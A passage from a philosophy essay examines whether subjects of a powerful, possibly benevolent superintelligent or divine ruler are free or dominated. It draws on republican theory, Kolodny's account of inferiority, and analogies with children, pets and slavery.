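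In a short reply, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Both possibilities do seem awkward for him. If some people understood the machine well enough to predict and steer it, they might be the real rulers, and Luck has said nothing in favour of them. If nobody understood it, nobody could tell whether it was dominating us for the right reasons. The ruler's subjects are in this second position. When it stops one of their projects that would have led to a massacre, they see only that the project has stopped.

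Luck could still be right that a ruler of the right kind would be worth having. He doesn't claim that we could recognise one, and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. But his claim is little help to people choosing a ruler, since a worse ruler might have the same record.

### Children

Luck finds some support for his view in parenting, which nearly everyone accepts although it gives adults enormous power over people who never agreed to it. He cites Anca Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020), which argues that adults can't bring up children properly without dominating them to some extent.

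Young children can't control anyone's power over them, so Gheaus uses a different test from Pettit's later one. Adults dominate a child if they hold power over her that doesn't track her interests. These include her well-being and what Gheaus calls respect interests, such as becoming able to run her own life and making more of her own decisions as that ability grows.

Parents can't always track these interests. They live with the child and make many decisions in a hurry, some of which suit them better than her. A father may take the family to a football match because he likes football, although his daughter would have got more out of the zoo. Only constant surveillance could prevent every abuse of this discretion, and it would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus therefore thinks it is in children's interests for the people who raise them to have some dominating power, but not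 for anyone to use it against them.

That comes close to saying that domination can be good for the dominated. But Gheaus regards it as regrettable even when necessary, and thinks we should keep it to the minimum children's interests require. It isn't enough that a child is better off with her parents than with nobody. Even very bad parents usually pass that test, since a small child with nobody would die. So did Roman fathers, who had the power of life and death over their children.

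Gheaus's proposals are fairly radical. She would take away parents' right to exclude other adults from a child's life, except where the exclusion is for the child's sake. Parents now have a near-monopoly on care because they can usually exclude whomever they like. They can dismiss a nanny the child loves or move to another city. Gheaus also suggests compulsory day care and something like non-religious godparents, so that every child has other adults to turn to. A schoolchild could choose to spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher instead of playing sport with her parents.

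By this standard, the ruler has far more power than it could justify. Like parents, it might need discretion to act quickly in an emergency, but intimacy can hardly require the power to kill or remake anyone. Gheaus's remedy would also require other carers whom the ruler couldn't exclude, and the ruler's subjects have none.

Brooks (2024), in *Republican Children*, argues that parents can raise children without dominating them. Pettit says that domination is an evil for everyone, but he leaves children out of his conception of the citizenry. Brooks thinks the theory can include them, because republicans object only to power that nobody suitable controls. A police officer decides whether to arrest a suspect, but she doesn't dominate him if she keeps within rules that the public controls. Likewise, parents may raise a child as a vegetarian or take her to church, but they may not starve her,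 and the public sets those limits.

The obvious difficulty is that children have no say in what the public decides. Brooks answers that adults don't take part in every decision either, and that some decisions need knowledge most adults lack. When critics object that children are excluded as a class, he replies that they are excluded only until they grow up, when they will help set the rules for the next generation of parents.

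A nine-year-old might doubt that getting to set the rules later will help her, since she has to live under them now. If she died at ten, she would never get her turn, but it would be odd to conclude that her parents had dominated her while a surviving classmate's parents had not dominated their child. Both girls are protected because courts, teachers and relatives can restrain their parents today. Nobody can restrain the ruler, so Brooks's defence of parents doesn't extend to it.

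Alimi agrees that parents need outside restraint, and gives the example of Alphonso in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, who can abuse his stepdaughter Celie because she has no power to resist him. He also answers people who think a parent's or a god's rule is just because of its benefits. Suppose a man in the American South before the Civil War finds an abandoned black child in the woods and takes her home as his slave. He is kind, and any other master would be crueller. If he freed her, somebody might capture her, and smuggling her north would be nearly as dangerous. She may be better off with him than in any other life she could reasonably hope for, but Alimi thinks their relationship is still unjust.

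The example shows that an arrangement can benefit someone and still be unjust. But the kind master has an excuse that the ruler lacks. Other people's laws and violence have left him with no good way to free the child, and those people are responsible for much of the injustice. Nobody forces the ruler to keep its power. If it could safely give up some of that power and doesn't, it can't defend itself by saying that its subjects are better off than they would be under something worse.

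The comparison with children also fails because children grow up. Parents decide for children partly so that the children will one day decide for themselves. Pettit himself advises parents to give a child "more-or-less unconditional sovereignty" over some area, however small. The ruler's subjects are already adults who can keep promises, learn from mistakes and look after their own children. The existence of a better mind doesn't make them incompetent at any of this, just as the existence of geniuses doesn't mean that fairly intelligent people need guardians.

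People have often ignored this when it suited them. Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty and, a few lines later, excluded whole societies he considered backward. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill worked for the East India Company for most of his life, and he was wrong about the people it governed. But even he thought such a government had to prepare its subjects to do without it.

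The ruler could try to meet that condition by raising its subjects' abilities until they could understand it and hold it to account. This would mean altering their minds, so they would have to agree to each step while they were still able to refuse. A ruler that could do this but refused when its subjects asked would resemble a parent who keeps a child uneducated so that she will always need looking after.

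### Pets, horses and citizens

Animals may be a better comparison than children because they don't grow up to be our equals. *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (Cochrane, 2009) argues that for most animals the loss of freedom is harmless in itself, so a dog is harmed by cruelty or neglect but not merely by being owned.

Cochrane says someone has an interest in a thing if it makes her life go better for her. Most human adults have an interest in liberty apart from any pleasure it brings. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank lives happily among friends without knowing that they are actors and his life is a television programme. Most viewers think he would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. Likewise, a woman raised to want only to serve her master gets everything she wants, but her life would be better if she were free.

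Cochrane's explanation is that both people are autonomous. They can form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life, and someone else has taken that choice away from them. Most animals have desires but show no sign of being able to assess them. A trainer who bred and raised a child to be a gymnast would be forcing a way of life on someone who could have chosen another. A horse bred for show-jumping could never have chosen its way of life. The horse is harmed if the training hurts it, but not simply because someone else decided what it would do.

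Some philosophers reply that animals do better when they live as their species naturally lives. Cochrane thinks this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag that fights over territory may be a good specimen, but if he dies slowly of his wounds, the fight was not good for him. Cochrane is more cautious about great apes, whales and dolphins, which may be autonomous. According to a review in Global Policy, he kept both the view and these exceptions in a later book.

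On this account, people may keep dogs because dogs can't form and revise plans for their lives, and the fact that people can is a reason why the ruler may not keep them. The ruler might answer that humans are hardly more autonomous than dogs by its standards, since their plans only rearrange a few inherited desires. But Truman's loss doesn't depend on how he compares with anyone else. He is able to revise his plans and the producers prevent him from doing so, and he would be just as much a victim if they were a thousand times better at revising theirs.

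Cochrane's account less clearly explains what is wrong with a ruler that leaves people alone. He says autonomous people have an intrinsic interest both in governing themselves and in not being dominated. But in both his examples, someone else has already shaped the people's lives. The subjects of a ruler that never acts can form, revise and pursue whatever plans they like. If liberty is valuable because of autonomy, he needs a further argument to show that unused power damages autonomy.

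*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* rejects Cochrane's view that an interest in liberty requires the capacity for self-government. It argues that any being capable of agency has this interest, with liberty understood as the absence of interference or of domination. A dog that pulls towards the park is acting on its own purposes, whether or not it can reflect on them. If acting on its own purposes is enough to give a being an interest in liberty, then greater ability justifies even less control over less capable beings than Cochrane allows.

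Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka go further and propose making domesticated animals citizens. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson 2014) argues that justice requires this in addition to compassionate care and basic rights. An unpublished paper of theirs, quoted in the law-blog post *Citizenship* (2014), gives some of the reasons: these animals already live in our communities and under our government, and humans made them dependent by domesticating them. Donaldson and Kymlicka want them to have representation and a part in running the community. In a later book, which Meijer discusses with Donaldson in *Doing Politics with Animals*, they deny that only humans can engage in politics and draw on research into animal cultures and societies.

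Many pets couldn't manage without people because people domesticated their ancestors. Similarly, if the ruler spent centuries doing everything for its subjects until they could no longer feed themselves, its rule would have caused their helplessness, which would make it a poor justification for that rule.

But it is hard to see how representation would free animals from domination, since humans would still decide whether to listen. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues that rights alone leave animals dominated, and that non-domination requires reciprocity, for which the basis between humans and other animals seems very weak. Humans under the ruler would be in the animals' position. They could ask it for rights, but they would have little to offer in return and no way to make it keep its word.

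The differences between the three relationships are easier to see side by side.

| | Can they run their own lives? | Will they outgrow the one in charge? | Can anybody else restrain the one in charge? | Can they object to the power itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | Not yet | Yes | Yes: relatives, teachers, courts | Not at first |
| Pets | Only in part | No | Yes: other people, through animal-welfare law | No, though they can show what they want |
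| The ruler's subjects | Yes, well or badly | Not unless it raises their abilities | No | Yes |

The ruler's subjects can object to its power even when it isn't using it. As far as anyone knows, a cat can't do this, though it can protest when it is put in a carrier to go to the vet. The subjects can also say what they want. Having to guess, as the owner of a sick cat must, is one of the better excuses for deciding on someone else's behalf, and the ruler doesn't have that excuse.

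The ruler may think its subjects' objections are as confused as the cat's. It may often be right about particular decisions, because it can see consequences that they can't. But someone who says "this should have been my decision" isn't making a prediction, so the ruler's better foresight doesn't show that she is wrong.

### The Eloi and the Morlocks

A ruler might be entitled to rule simply because it is so much greater than its subjects, rather than because of anything they lack. Alimi considers this as a defence of God and compares it with the way people treat laboratory rats. Researchers infect, shock and isolate rats, which they would never do to people. If human superiority justifies this, and a greater superiority justifies more, then God may do almost anything to us. In the Book of Job, Job's friend Bildad compares human beings to maggots and worms.

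Alimi doesn't decide whether people are entitled to treat rats this way. He replies with an example adapted from H. G. Wells's 1895 novel *The Time Machine*. A million years from now, humanity's descendants have split into two species. The Eloi are beautiful, intelligent, gentle and virtuous. The Morlocks are ugly, stupid, brutish and vicious, but they can recognise when someone mistreats or dominates them, and can complain about it. Alimi thinks it would still be unjust for the Eloi to enslave them. If he is right, superior worth doesn't justify mastery, at least over beings who can understand what is happening to them.

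The example is well chosen because it gives the Eloi every advantage that Aristotle wanted in a master. It also makes the Morlocks vicious, but a Morlock's attack on someone is a reason to stop or punish him, not to own him or other Morlocks who have attacked nobody.

However, slavery usually involves forced labour as well as unchecked power, and the labour may explain much of our reaction. Suppose instead that the Eloi own nobody and take nothing. They have as much power over the Morlocks as before, but they use it only to stop one Morlock from killing another. Many people who were sure that the slavery was unjust will be less sure about this. But they would probably feel the same if the Eloi had this power without any special beauty or virtue, which suggests that greatness doesn't justify the milder arrangement either.

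## Whether the complaint is about freedom or about inferior standing

A Morlock whom the Eloi never hindered, and who could do everything he wanted, might still resent ranking below them. His complaint would be about his standing. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that complaints of this kind underlie much of what people say about freedom and power. If he is right, republicans have noticed a real wrong in having a master but have misdescribed it as a lack of freedom. The ruler's subjects might then have a serious complaint even if they are free.

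### The claim against inferiority

Kolodny thinks people can make three basic kinds of claim on one another. They can ask for help in leading a fulfilling life, such as access to clean water or an education. They can demand that others leave their bodies, and perhaps their property, alone. And they can object to being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. He calls this last kind a claim against inferiority, and argues that we can't explain many ordinary convictions without it.

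Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, explains the book's main example. In it, a state gives everyone all the help they could fairly ask for and uses force only in justified defence. Nobody can accuse it of neglect or assault, yet most people think even this state needs a justification. Kolodny thinks this is because a state puts some people above others.

Kolodny gives a smaller example in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, an undated draft that predates his finished book. A boss has good enough business reasons to fire an employee and good enough reasons to keep him, so firing him outright would not be wrong. Instead the boss tells him, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired". The offer seems to help the employee, since he can now keep a job he had no right to keep. Kolodny thinks the boss still wrongs him by using his position for a private purpose. Icardi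 (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this is an ordinary threat, because until the boss spoke, the employee could keep his job without washing anything. Her reply works if the boss would otherwise have kept him, but not if the boss was about to fire him.

Inferiority can take three forms. One person may be under another's power, as a slave is under his owner's. Someone may also have less power than other people, even if none of them has power over her. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) describes an imaginary society without taxis where drivers sometimes pick up white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never black ones. A driver who passes a black hitchhiker doesn't interfere with her, but she lacks a way of getting about that white people have. Finally, someone may receive less regard, which includes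 respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve her interests. In another of the paper's examples, the announced punishments for assaulting white people are harsher than those for assaulting black people, although both deter attackers equally well. Black people are no less safe, but the law still treats them as mattering less.

Kolodny objects less, or not at all, to an inequality of this kind if it is brief, easy to escape or limited in what it covers. A flight attendant can tell passengers to sit down, but her authority over them ends when they leave the plane. It also helps if the people are equals in some other relationship, as a manager and a worker might be in a choir. But the ruler's power over its subjects is permanent, inescapable and unlimited, and they never meet it as equals anywhere else.

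People can't easily escape officials either, so Kolodny adds conditions on officials' power. It must serve reasons that don't depend on the officials' own interests or attachments, and officials should use no more discretion than those reasons require. An official who meets these conditions separates her office from herself. The people she deals with are then subject to the office more than to her, and nobody can be inferior to an office.

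### Kolodny's objections to republican freedom

Kolodny objects in his draft, much as Simpson does, that republicans make domination inescapable because they count any agent that could interfere with you, even a whole people, as dominating you. He adds that if every other person and organisation decided to interfere with you at once, nobody would be left to stop them.

Unlike Simpson, Kolodny concludes that the complaint is really about inferior standing, not mere exposure to other people's power. His evidence is the republicans' own examples, such as the priest and the seminarian or the warden and the inmate. In each pair, one person ranks above the other in an established hierarchy, and Kolodny thinks we are reacting to that ranking. He also thinks Pettit's eyeball test detects equal standing rather than safety from power, since two boxers can look each other in the eye before a fight even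 though each is about to hit the other.

Kolodny also has his own explanation of why it angers us to hear that a master leaves his slave alone only because it pleases him. He thinks we are angry because the master is already using his power over another person to suit himself, not because of what would happen if his mood changed. No acceptable reason for having that power could allow him to use it this way.

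These explanations can lead to different judgments of the ruler. Suppose one ruler leaves its subjects alone because it finds them amusing, and another does so because it has concluded that they all do better that way. Both have the same power and have treated their subjects the same way. Pettit would say both dominate their subjects. Kolodny could say only the amused ruler treats its subjects as inferiors, because the other doesn't base its decisions on its own tastes.

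But Kolodny's conditions also require a good reason for anyone to have the power at all. A ruler that prevents wars may have such a reason. It is harder to find one for a ruler that never acts, unless people behave better because they know it is there. So, oddly, a ruler's power may be easier to justify under these conditions if the ruler sometimes interferes.

### Pettit's reply

In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a seminar at New York University in September 2026, Pettit replies to Kolodny's book. He uses "subordination" for what Kolodny usually calls inferiority. Kolodny holds that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to rank, which Pettit thinks is quite wrong. On Pettit's view, a master is someone with power over others, and he ranks above them because people know about that power. A slave may resent his low rank, but his more obvious complaint is that his master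 can do what he likes to him.

Pettit doesn't claim that slavery settles the matter in his favour. He quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who observes that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Each has several features that would be enough on their own to condemn it, so both sides can cite these practices. Pettit concludes that domination and subordination are different complaints.

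Pettit also denies that republicans worry about mere possibilities. In his view, someone dominates you only if they already have the power to interfere with you, not if they might one day acquire it. A thug who might move to your town doesn't dominate you, but the ruler can already do anything to its subjects.

This distinction gives Pettit another reply to the objection that Simpson and Kolodny share. He argues that citizens have ready-made plans for voting a government out or taking it to court, but none for attacking one person. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road but have no plan for attacking cyclists together. Even if this reply is too kind to democracies, it can't be used to defend the ruler, which can make a new plan whenever it likes.

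Pettit holds that being under someone's power is objectionable in itself, however unlikely that person is to use it. The distinction between the two kinds of possibility doesn't show this, so it won't persuade people who think the gentle giant's neighbours are free.

Icardi thinks the two sides are closer than Kolodny admits. She relies on the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that a power to interfere is domination only if the structure of society gives it to someone. A mugger who catches a person alone in a park has an opportunity that he will lose as soon as somebody else turns up. If he is a man threatening a woman in a society with sexist norms, his power over her is more lasting. Kolodny replies that Gädeke is describing social hierarchy, so her account supports his view.

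The ruler is an awkward case for Gädeke. Its power comes from its own abilities, as the mugger's comes from his gun, but nobody will ever stop it. In human societies, people rarely have lasting power over others without support from laws or customs, so we seldom have to ask whether the permanence or the support matters more. The ruler's subjects would hardly feel better to learn that no law or custom supported it, which suggests that permanence matters more.

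### Whether anyone has to notice

Pettit treats subordination as a broader complaint than domination, since it includes having less power or regard than others even if nobody could interfere with you. He holds that domination becomes serious when it threatens a person's basic liberties, while subordination becomes serious when the inequality is not brief, escapable or similarly limited.

The most important contrast for the ruler's subjects concerns awareness. People can be dominated without ever finding out, but on Pettit's reading of Kolodny, nobody can be subordinated without registering it. He quotes Kolodny's list of what turns an inequality of power into subordination. Kolodny calls the stronger person Hyman and the weaker one Loman:

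- Hyman uses his power over Loman.
- Hyman endorses having it. He might welcome it, accept gifts meant to placate him, or want Loman to submit.
- Loman submits. He might fear what Hyman could do, feel grateful for what Hyman doesn't do, or merely act as if he had these feelings.

If Pettit's reading is right, a hidden ruler dominates its subjects but can't subordinate them. The passages he quotes don't clearly support this. He writes that Hyman uses his power "presumably in a way that the weaker registers", and nothing in Kolodny's list requires Loman to notice that Hyman welcomes his power. Suppose a hidden ruler watches its subjects mainly for the pleasure of being so far above them. By Kolodny's list, it seems to be treating them as inferiors, although none of them knows it exists. If they found out, they might well feel that it had demeaned them all along.

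### Whether the ruler or its subjects could end it

Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, people can end subordination without changing the law. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards Nora, and perhaps even regretted the power the law gave him, Nora would have no complaint of subordination on that account, but Pettit thinks she would still be dominated.

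The ruler could apparently do as this kinder Torvald does, never using its power and taking no satisfaction in having it. Icardi reads Kolodny as reaching the same conclusion about the gentle giant, who dominates the villagers without making them his inferiors. A ruler that acts rarely does use its power, so it would also have to meet conditions like those for officials, including treating similar cases alike. If it stopped one unwise marriage, it would have to stop every other that was just as unwise.

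Pettit suspects that Kolodny would be satisfied if officials met such conditions out of conscience, without being forced to. If so, a conscientious ruler could meet most of them too. It would struggle to meet the condition that officials be accountable to citizens, because its subjects could do nothing if they found its explanations unsatisfactory. Even so, a well-behaved ruler would come much closer to meeting Kolodny's standards than Pettit's.

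Torvald can sincerely regret his power because he can't repeal the marriage laws by himself. The ruler may be able to give up some of its power, so its regret would be less convincing if it gave up none. It might have good reason to keep the power to prevent wars, and it could keep that power reluctantly. But if it also kept the power to remake people despite having no use for it, its subjects could fairly suspect that it liked having that power.

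The subjects' part might be even harder. They would have to stop fearing a mind that could destroy them. They would also have to stop being grateful that it hadn't, because Kolodny counts gratitude for unused power as submission. Pettit suggests they could cultivate indifference or defiance. But he points out that people who could end their subordination by refusing to submit have only themselves to blame if they don't, which would be a harsh thing to tell a frightened slave.

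Kolodny can avoid this consequence if any one item on his list is enough for subordination. Pettit introduces the list that way, but he then argues as if either party could end the subordination alone. If only one party does its part to end it, the subordination continues on the first reading but ends on the second.

| Does the ruler use or welcome its power? | Do the subjects submit? | Are they subordinated, if either party can end it alone? | Are they subordinated, if any one item is enough? |
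|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

On the reading in the last column, a slave can't end his subordination by being brave, so nobody can blame him for failing to. But that reading also makes things harder for the ruler, which could behave perfectly and still have inferiors as long as some of its subjects were afraid of it. It could remove their fear by remaking them, but that would be about the most extreme use of its power possible.

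Reassurance would be better than remaking, though it might not work. Wilson thinks equal relationships matter partly because they assure vulnerable people that others won't try to subordinate them. People gain this confidence from how others have treated them over time. But the ruler's subjects could watch it behave well for centuries and still have little idea what it thought of them.

### Whether a different kind of mind can outrank anyone

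Kolodny limits the complaint to relations between individual natural persons. He asks what it would mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble, and calls the idea a category mistake. He also excludes forces of nature. You don't rank below a mountain, even though it is bigger than you, will outlast you and could kill you with an avalanche.

If the ruler is a machine or a god, it isn't a natural person, so this theory, taken literally, implies that its subjects can't be its inferiors. They would also be free in one of the senses Kolodny accepts, which is having no master. He defines this as the absence of certain relationships between persons. A hermit has this freedom because he has no such relationships, and the ruler's subjects would have it because their ruler isn't a natural person and so can't be their master.

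That is hard to believe, because the ruler, unlike a mountain, can give orders, take sides, accept flattery and despise people. If it found its subjects ridiculous, they would have reason to mind.

A company can give orders too, and Kolodny still excludes it. But when people are subject to an organisation, he looks for the individuals behind it. He writes that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people, and that citizens can be inferior to them. He also allows that a slave whom a family owns jointly may be inferior to each member. If the ruler is a group of minds, its subjects might likewise be inferior to each mind. If the ruler is a single mind, it has no other individuals behind it and seems more like a person than a company.

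The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes workplaces where an algorithm assigns work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind, and where workers typically can't contest its decisions. A worker there might feel that the managers who installed the program looked down on her. It would be odd for her to feel that the program looked down on her if it had no attitude towards her. If having attitudes towards people is what matters, the ruler is more like the managers than the program.

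Kolodny might still resist including the ruler, because he traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by human symbols and self-consciousness. Hens rank themselves against other hens. If people likewise care mainly about their rank among people, they might not feel outranked by a nonhuman mind. For the same reason, Hume's weak but rational creatures might not feel outranked by us.

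This may be partly right. If the ruler had once been a girl at the local school and had acquired all its powers at thirty, her old classmates might find her rule humiliating, even if they wouldn't feel that way about an equally restrained mind from elsewhere. Yet both rulers could do exactly the same things to them, so being at her mercy would be no worse than being at the other's. But people have knelt to gods they never regarded as rivals, so they can feel inferior to a ruler who was never their equal.

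If the ruler falls outside the theory, its subjects keep their other claims against it. Altering someone's mind would surely be an invasion of her person. But Kolodny thinks that whether we can complain of invasion depends on what we can predict others will do, not on what they could do. Subjects who could be sure that the ruler would never touch them would therefore have nothing to complain about. The subjects in the original case can't be sure, because they don't fully understand their ruler.

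Even a ruler that couldn't outrank anyone could make some of its subjects inferior to others. If it granted one family's requests and ignored everybody else's, that family would have far more power than its neighbours. The neighbours would then have the complaint Kolodny describes, about standing beneath other human beings. The ruler could avoid this by listening to everyone equally or to nobody.

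Kolodny's definition of equal influence doesn't clearly favour a ruler that listens to its subjects over one that ignores them. He says people have equal influence if each has as much opportunity as any other individual to affect how those in power use it. If the ruler doesn't count as an individual, subjects whom it completely ignores meet this standard, because none of them has any opportunity to influence it. If the ruler does count, they fall far short of the standard, because it decides everything. The second result is much easier to accept, which is a reason to treat the ruler as someone who can outrank them.

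## Whether the concept of freedom should be redefined

Kolodny leaves the meaning of "freedom" unchanged and says that the subjects' real complaint is about their standing. Another response is to change the meaning, since ideas that people worked out among themselves may not suit a far more capable ruler. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would not have objected in principle to revising them. As Queloz reports in *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (2023), Dworkin thought we have to ask which conception of liberty we have most reason to accept, because we can't find out what liberty really is in the way we might analyse a sample of DNA.

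A new conception of freedom would still have to fit the clear cases. Nearly everyone agrees that an ordinary slave is unfree even if his master is kind, so a definition that counts him as free is probably no longer a definition of freedom. But Carter and Shnayderman, who defend the pure negative view, allow that a slave could be almost as free as anyone else if his master was extremely unlikely ever to interfere with him, to sell him, or to die without arranging his release. They think such a master is wildly unrealistic, but an undying ruler that never acts comes close to being one. Our judgment about ordinary slaves therefore doesn't settle whether that ruler's subjects are free.

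A conception of freedom should also help people choose between possible arrangements. The subjects might be able to ask the ruler to give up its power to remake them, to accept a veto, or to leave. A definition under which they were equally free, or equally unfree, in all three cases would not help them choose.

Finally, a new definition of freedom shouldn't count people as free merely because they have lost hope of anything better. Suppose that after three centuries of failed resistance, the subjects defined freedom as doing whatever the ruler doesn't mind. They would all become free on the day they adopted the definition, even though nothing else about their lives had changed.

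People are tempted to redefine freedom because they like to be called free. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, wrote that disputes about what freedom is are historically best understood as attempts by opposing parties to claim the word's good reputation for their own side. People who had given up resisting a far more capable ruler would have an obvious motive to do the same.

### Free from what, and to do what

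MacCallum himself proposes making claims about freedom more complete. He argues that every such claim has three parts, a person who is free, a constraint they are free *from*, and something they are free *to* do or become. If a speaker leaves out a part, the listener has to supply it. "Free beer" means that people are free from the usual market rules to drink the beer without paying. When Franklin Roosevelt called for freedom from hunger, he wanted people to be free from the economic and political conditions that kept them hungry despite their efforts to get food, not from hunger they chose by dieting.

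Philosophers, he complained, kept asking simply when people are free, as though they could be free or unfree without qualification. "Are the ruler's subjects free?" is a question of exactly this kind. Here are some more complete claims about one of them:

- She is free from her neighbours' violence to walk home at night.
- She is free from the ruler's interference to publish a book attacking it.
- She is not free from the ruler's power to live as nobody's subject.

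All three could be true together. The subjects can be free in relation to one another and unfree in relation to the ruler, and we can say so without giving "free" a new meaning.

The person in the formula can also be a group. MacCallum asks why colonial peoples might think themselves freer under local tyrants than under possibly benevolent foreign administrators. He says Berlin tended to treat this as a wish for status that people had confused with a wish for freedom. MacCallum thinks we should first examine the reasons for regarding rule by one's own people as self-rule. If those reasons are good, the subjects might be unfree as a people even though each could do almost anything she liked.

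Completing the claims clarifies what republicans have to defend. The ruler's unused power doesn't stop anyone from publishing a book, so republicans must say it stops people from doing something else, such as publishing without needing anyone's permission. The formula allows this, because its last part covers a person's circumstances as well as her actions. But it doesn't settle whether needing permission that nobody would ever refuse is a constraint, and someone who thinks the gentle giant's neighbours are free will say it isn't.

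Some philosophers doubt that the formula covers all claims about freedom. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner challenges the widespread belief that every intelligible claim must fit a single formula. *MacCallum, Baldwin and Green on Freedom* (2019) defends the formula's usefulness even for the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green's idea of freedom as self-realisation, which looks like one of the harder cases.

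A more practical worry is that people can cheat when they fill in the parts. John Locke wrote that a law which only fences us off from "bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. An admirer of the ruler could say the same when the ruler stops an unwise marriage. According to MacCallum, the admirer would have to show that the blocked activity is too trivial to count or that nobody could really want to do it. But a marriage isn't trivial, and the couple wanted it. The admirer may have good reasons for thinking the ruler was right to stop them, but the couple were still restrained.

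People who have lived under the ruler all their lives may come to think of it as a natural obstacle, like the weather. On most theories of freedom, natural obstacles don't make anyone unfree, so these subjects would count as free without any change to the definition. Treating the ruler this way would be a mistake, because the ruler, unlike the weather, decides what to do. That may be harder to keep in mind for people whose families have lived under it for generations.

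The main objection to MacCallum's proposal is that it doesn't rank the claims it produces. A slave with a kind master is free to go to market without his master's interference, but his master's power makes him unfree to live as nobody's slave. Both facts fit the formula, but it provides no way to determine which of them makes him a slave, or which of their unfreedoms the ruler's subjects should complain about first. The formula is more useful against false comfort, because a subject who has lost hope may stop mentioning the ruler's power over her, but the claim about that power is still true. The formula is therefore a good way to state the subjects' position, but they need another standard to judge it.

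### Whether only wrongful constraints count

*Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini, 2016) classifies conceptions of freedom by two questions. The first is whether a constraint makes someone unfree only if it is wrongful. The second is whether freedom must be robust, so that it would survive a change in what other people want. The answers produce four conceptions, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) sets out with examples. The conceptions differ on whether a justly imprisoned thief is unfree, and on whether a slave whose master leaves him alone is unfree.

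| | Any constraint counts | Only wrongful constraints count |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom need not be robust | *Non-interference*: the thief is unfree, the slave largely free | *Rightful freedom* (Robert Nozick, Dworkin): the thief is not unfree, and the slave is largely free |
| Freedom must be robust | *Independence*: both are unfree | *Non-domination*: the thief is not unfree, the slave is |

Pettit objects to his place in the table. He says that a constraint counts if people don't control it, whether or not it is wrongful. List and Valentini answer that he can't avoid moral judgements. To say that a tax leaves a man free when he would rather not pay it, Pettit must decide which of the man's interests are legitimate.

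They prefer independence, the conception most earlier writers had overlooked. They think a conception of freedom should identify the constraints that need justifying and stay reasonably close to ordinary speech. Imprisoning a thief needs justifying even when the justification is excellent, and people do call prisoners unfree. Keeping a slave also needs justifying, however gently the master behaves. Only independence counts both the prisoner and the slave as unfree.

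Rightful freedom gives the wrong answer for both, and it would be dangerous to adopt under a ruler that is usually right. Dworkin developed it in reply to Berlin, who thought that liberty and equality inevitably conflict because complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs. For Dworkin, your liberty is only the part of your freedom that a government would be wrong to constrain. The wolves had no right to eat the lambs, so they lose no liberty when someone stops them. A ruler that acted only when it was right to act could therefore never reduce anybody's liberty, however often it acted. Dworkin also believed in a right to ethical independence, so he could still object if the ruler stopped a marriage. But if it stopped a war, he couldn't say that the people who wanted to fight had lost any liberty.

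Independence has the opposite fault. Carter and Shnayderman were criticizing this theory when they objected that a sleeping husband would be unfree because his wife could stab him, and that everyone else would be unfree too. They add that if the mere possibility of being stabbed takes away all of his freedom, the stabbing can't take away any more. They also consider List and Valentini's example of the Patriot Act, which gave the American government wide powers over citizens and residents. Joe is a white Christian who sells insurance in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. The government is much more likely to use its powers against Musa. If possibility is all that matters, the Act reduces their freedom equally, which few people in Musa's position would believe.

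List and Valentini could answer that only constraints the law permits matter. A slave-owner's ability to stop his slave from napping would then count against the slave's freedom, because the law allows it, but a wife's ability to stab her husband would not count against his. Carter and Shnayderman point out that the law also permits many ordinary nuisances. Your neighbour may lawfully mow his lawn while you are trying to sleep, so you would still be unfree to nap.

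Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, explains why the difficulty persists. Protecting one person from interference means interfering with others. An electric fence, for example, protects a landowner by stopping everyone else from walking across his estate. If every hindrance makes somebody unfree, each protection takes freedom from someone else, so people can't all have robust protection. A definition of freedom must either ignore some hindrances, as Pettit's does, or ask for less protection, as the pure negative view does.

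Moen notes that, as an exception, a dictator could have independence if he restrained everyone else so thoroughly that nobody could interfere with him. The ruler wouldn't even need to do that, since its subjects couldn't interfere with it if they tried. By this definition, the ruler is the only free agent in its world, and its subjects are no less free than the citizens of Denmark, who also lack independence. The definition is therefore a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to live under such a ruler.

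One could use MacCallum's formula to narrow the claim and ask only whether the subjects are robustly free from the ruler. Denmark then does better on this test, because it has no such ruler. But the sleeping husband would still be unfree in relation to his wife unless we added Pettit's condition about impunity.

Moen also suspects that ordinary intuitions about freedom contradict one another. Many people feel that a slave isn't free to do anything, since he needs his master's permission for all of it. Many also feel that people are free to do whatever they actually do. Together, these intuitions imply that a slave taking a nap is both free and not free to take it. If so, every consistent conception of freedom will conflict with some intuition, and it would be unreasonable to reject one just for that.

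### Freedom by degrees and in particular areas

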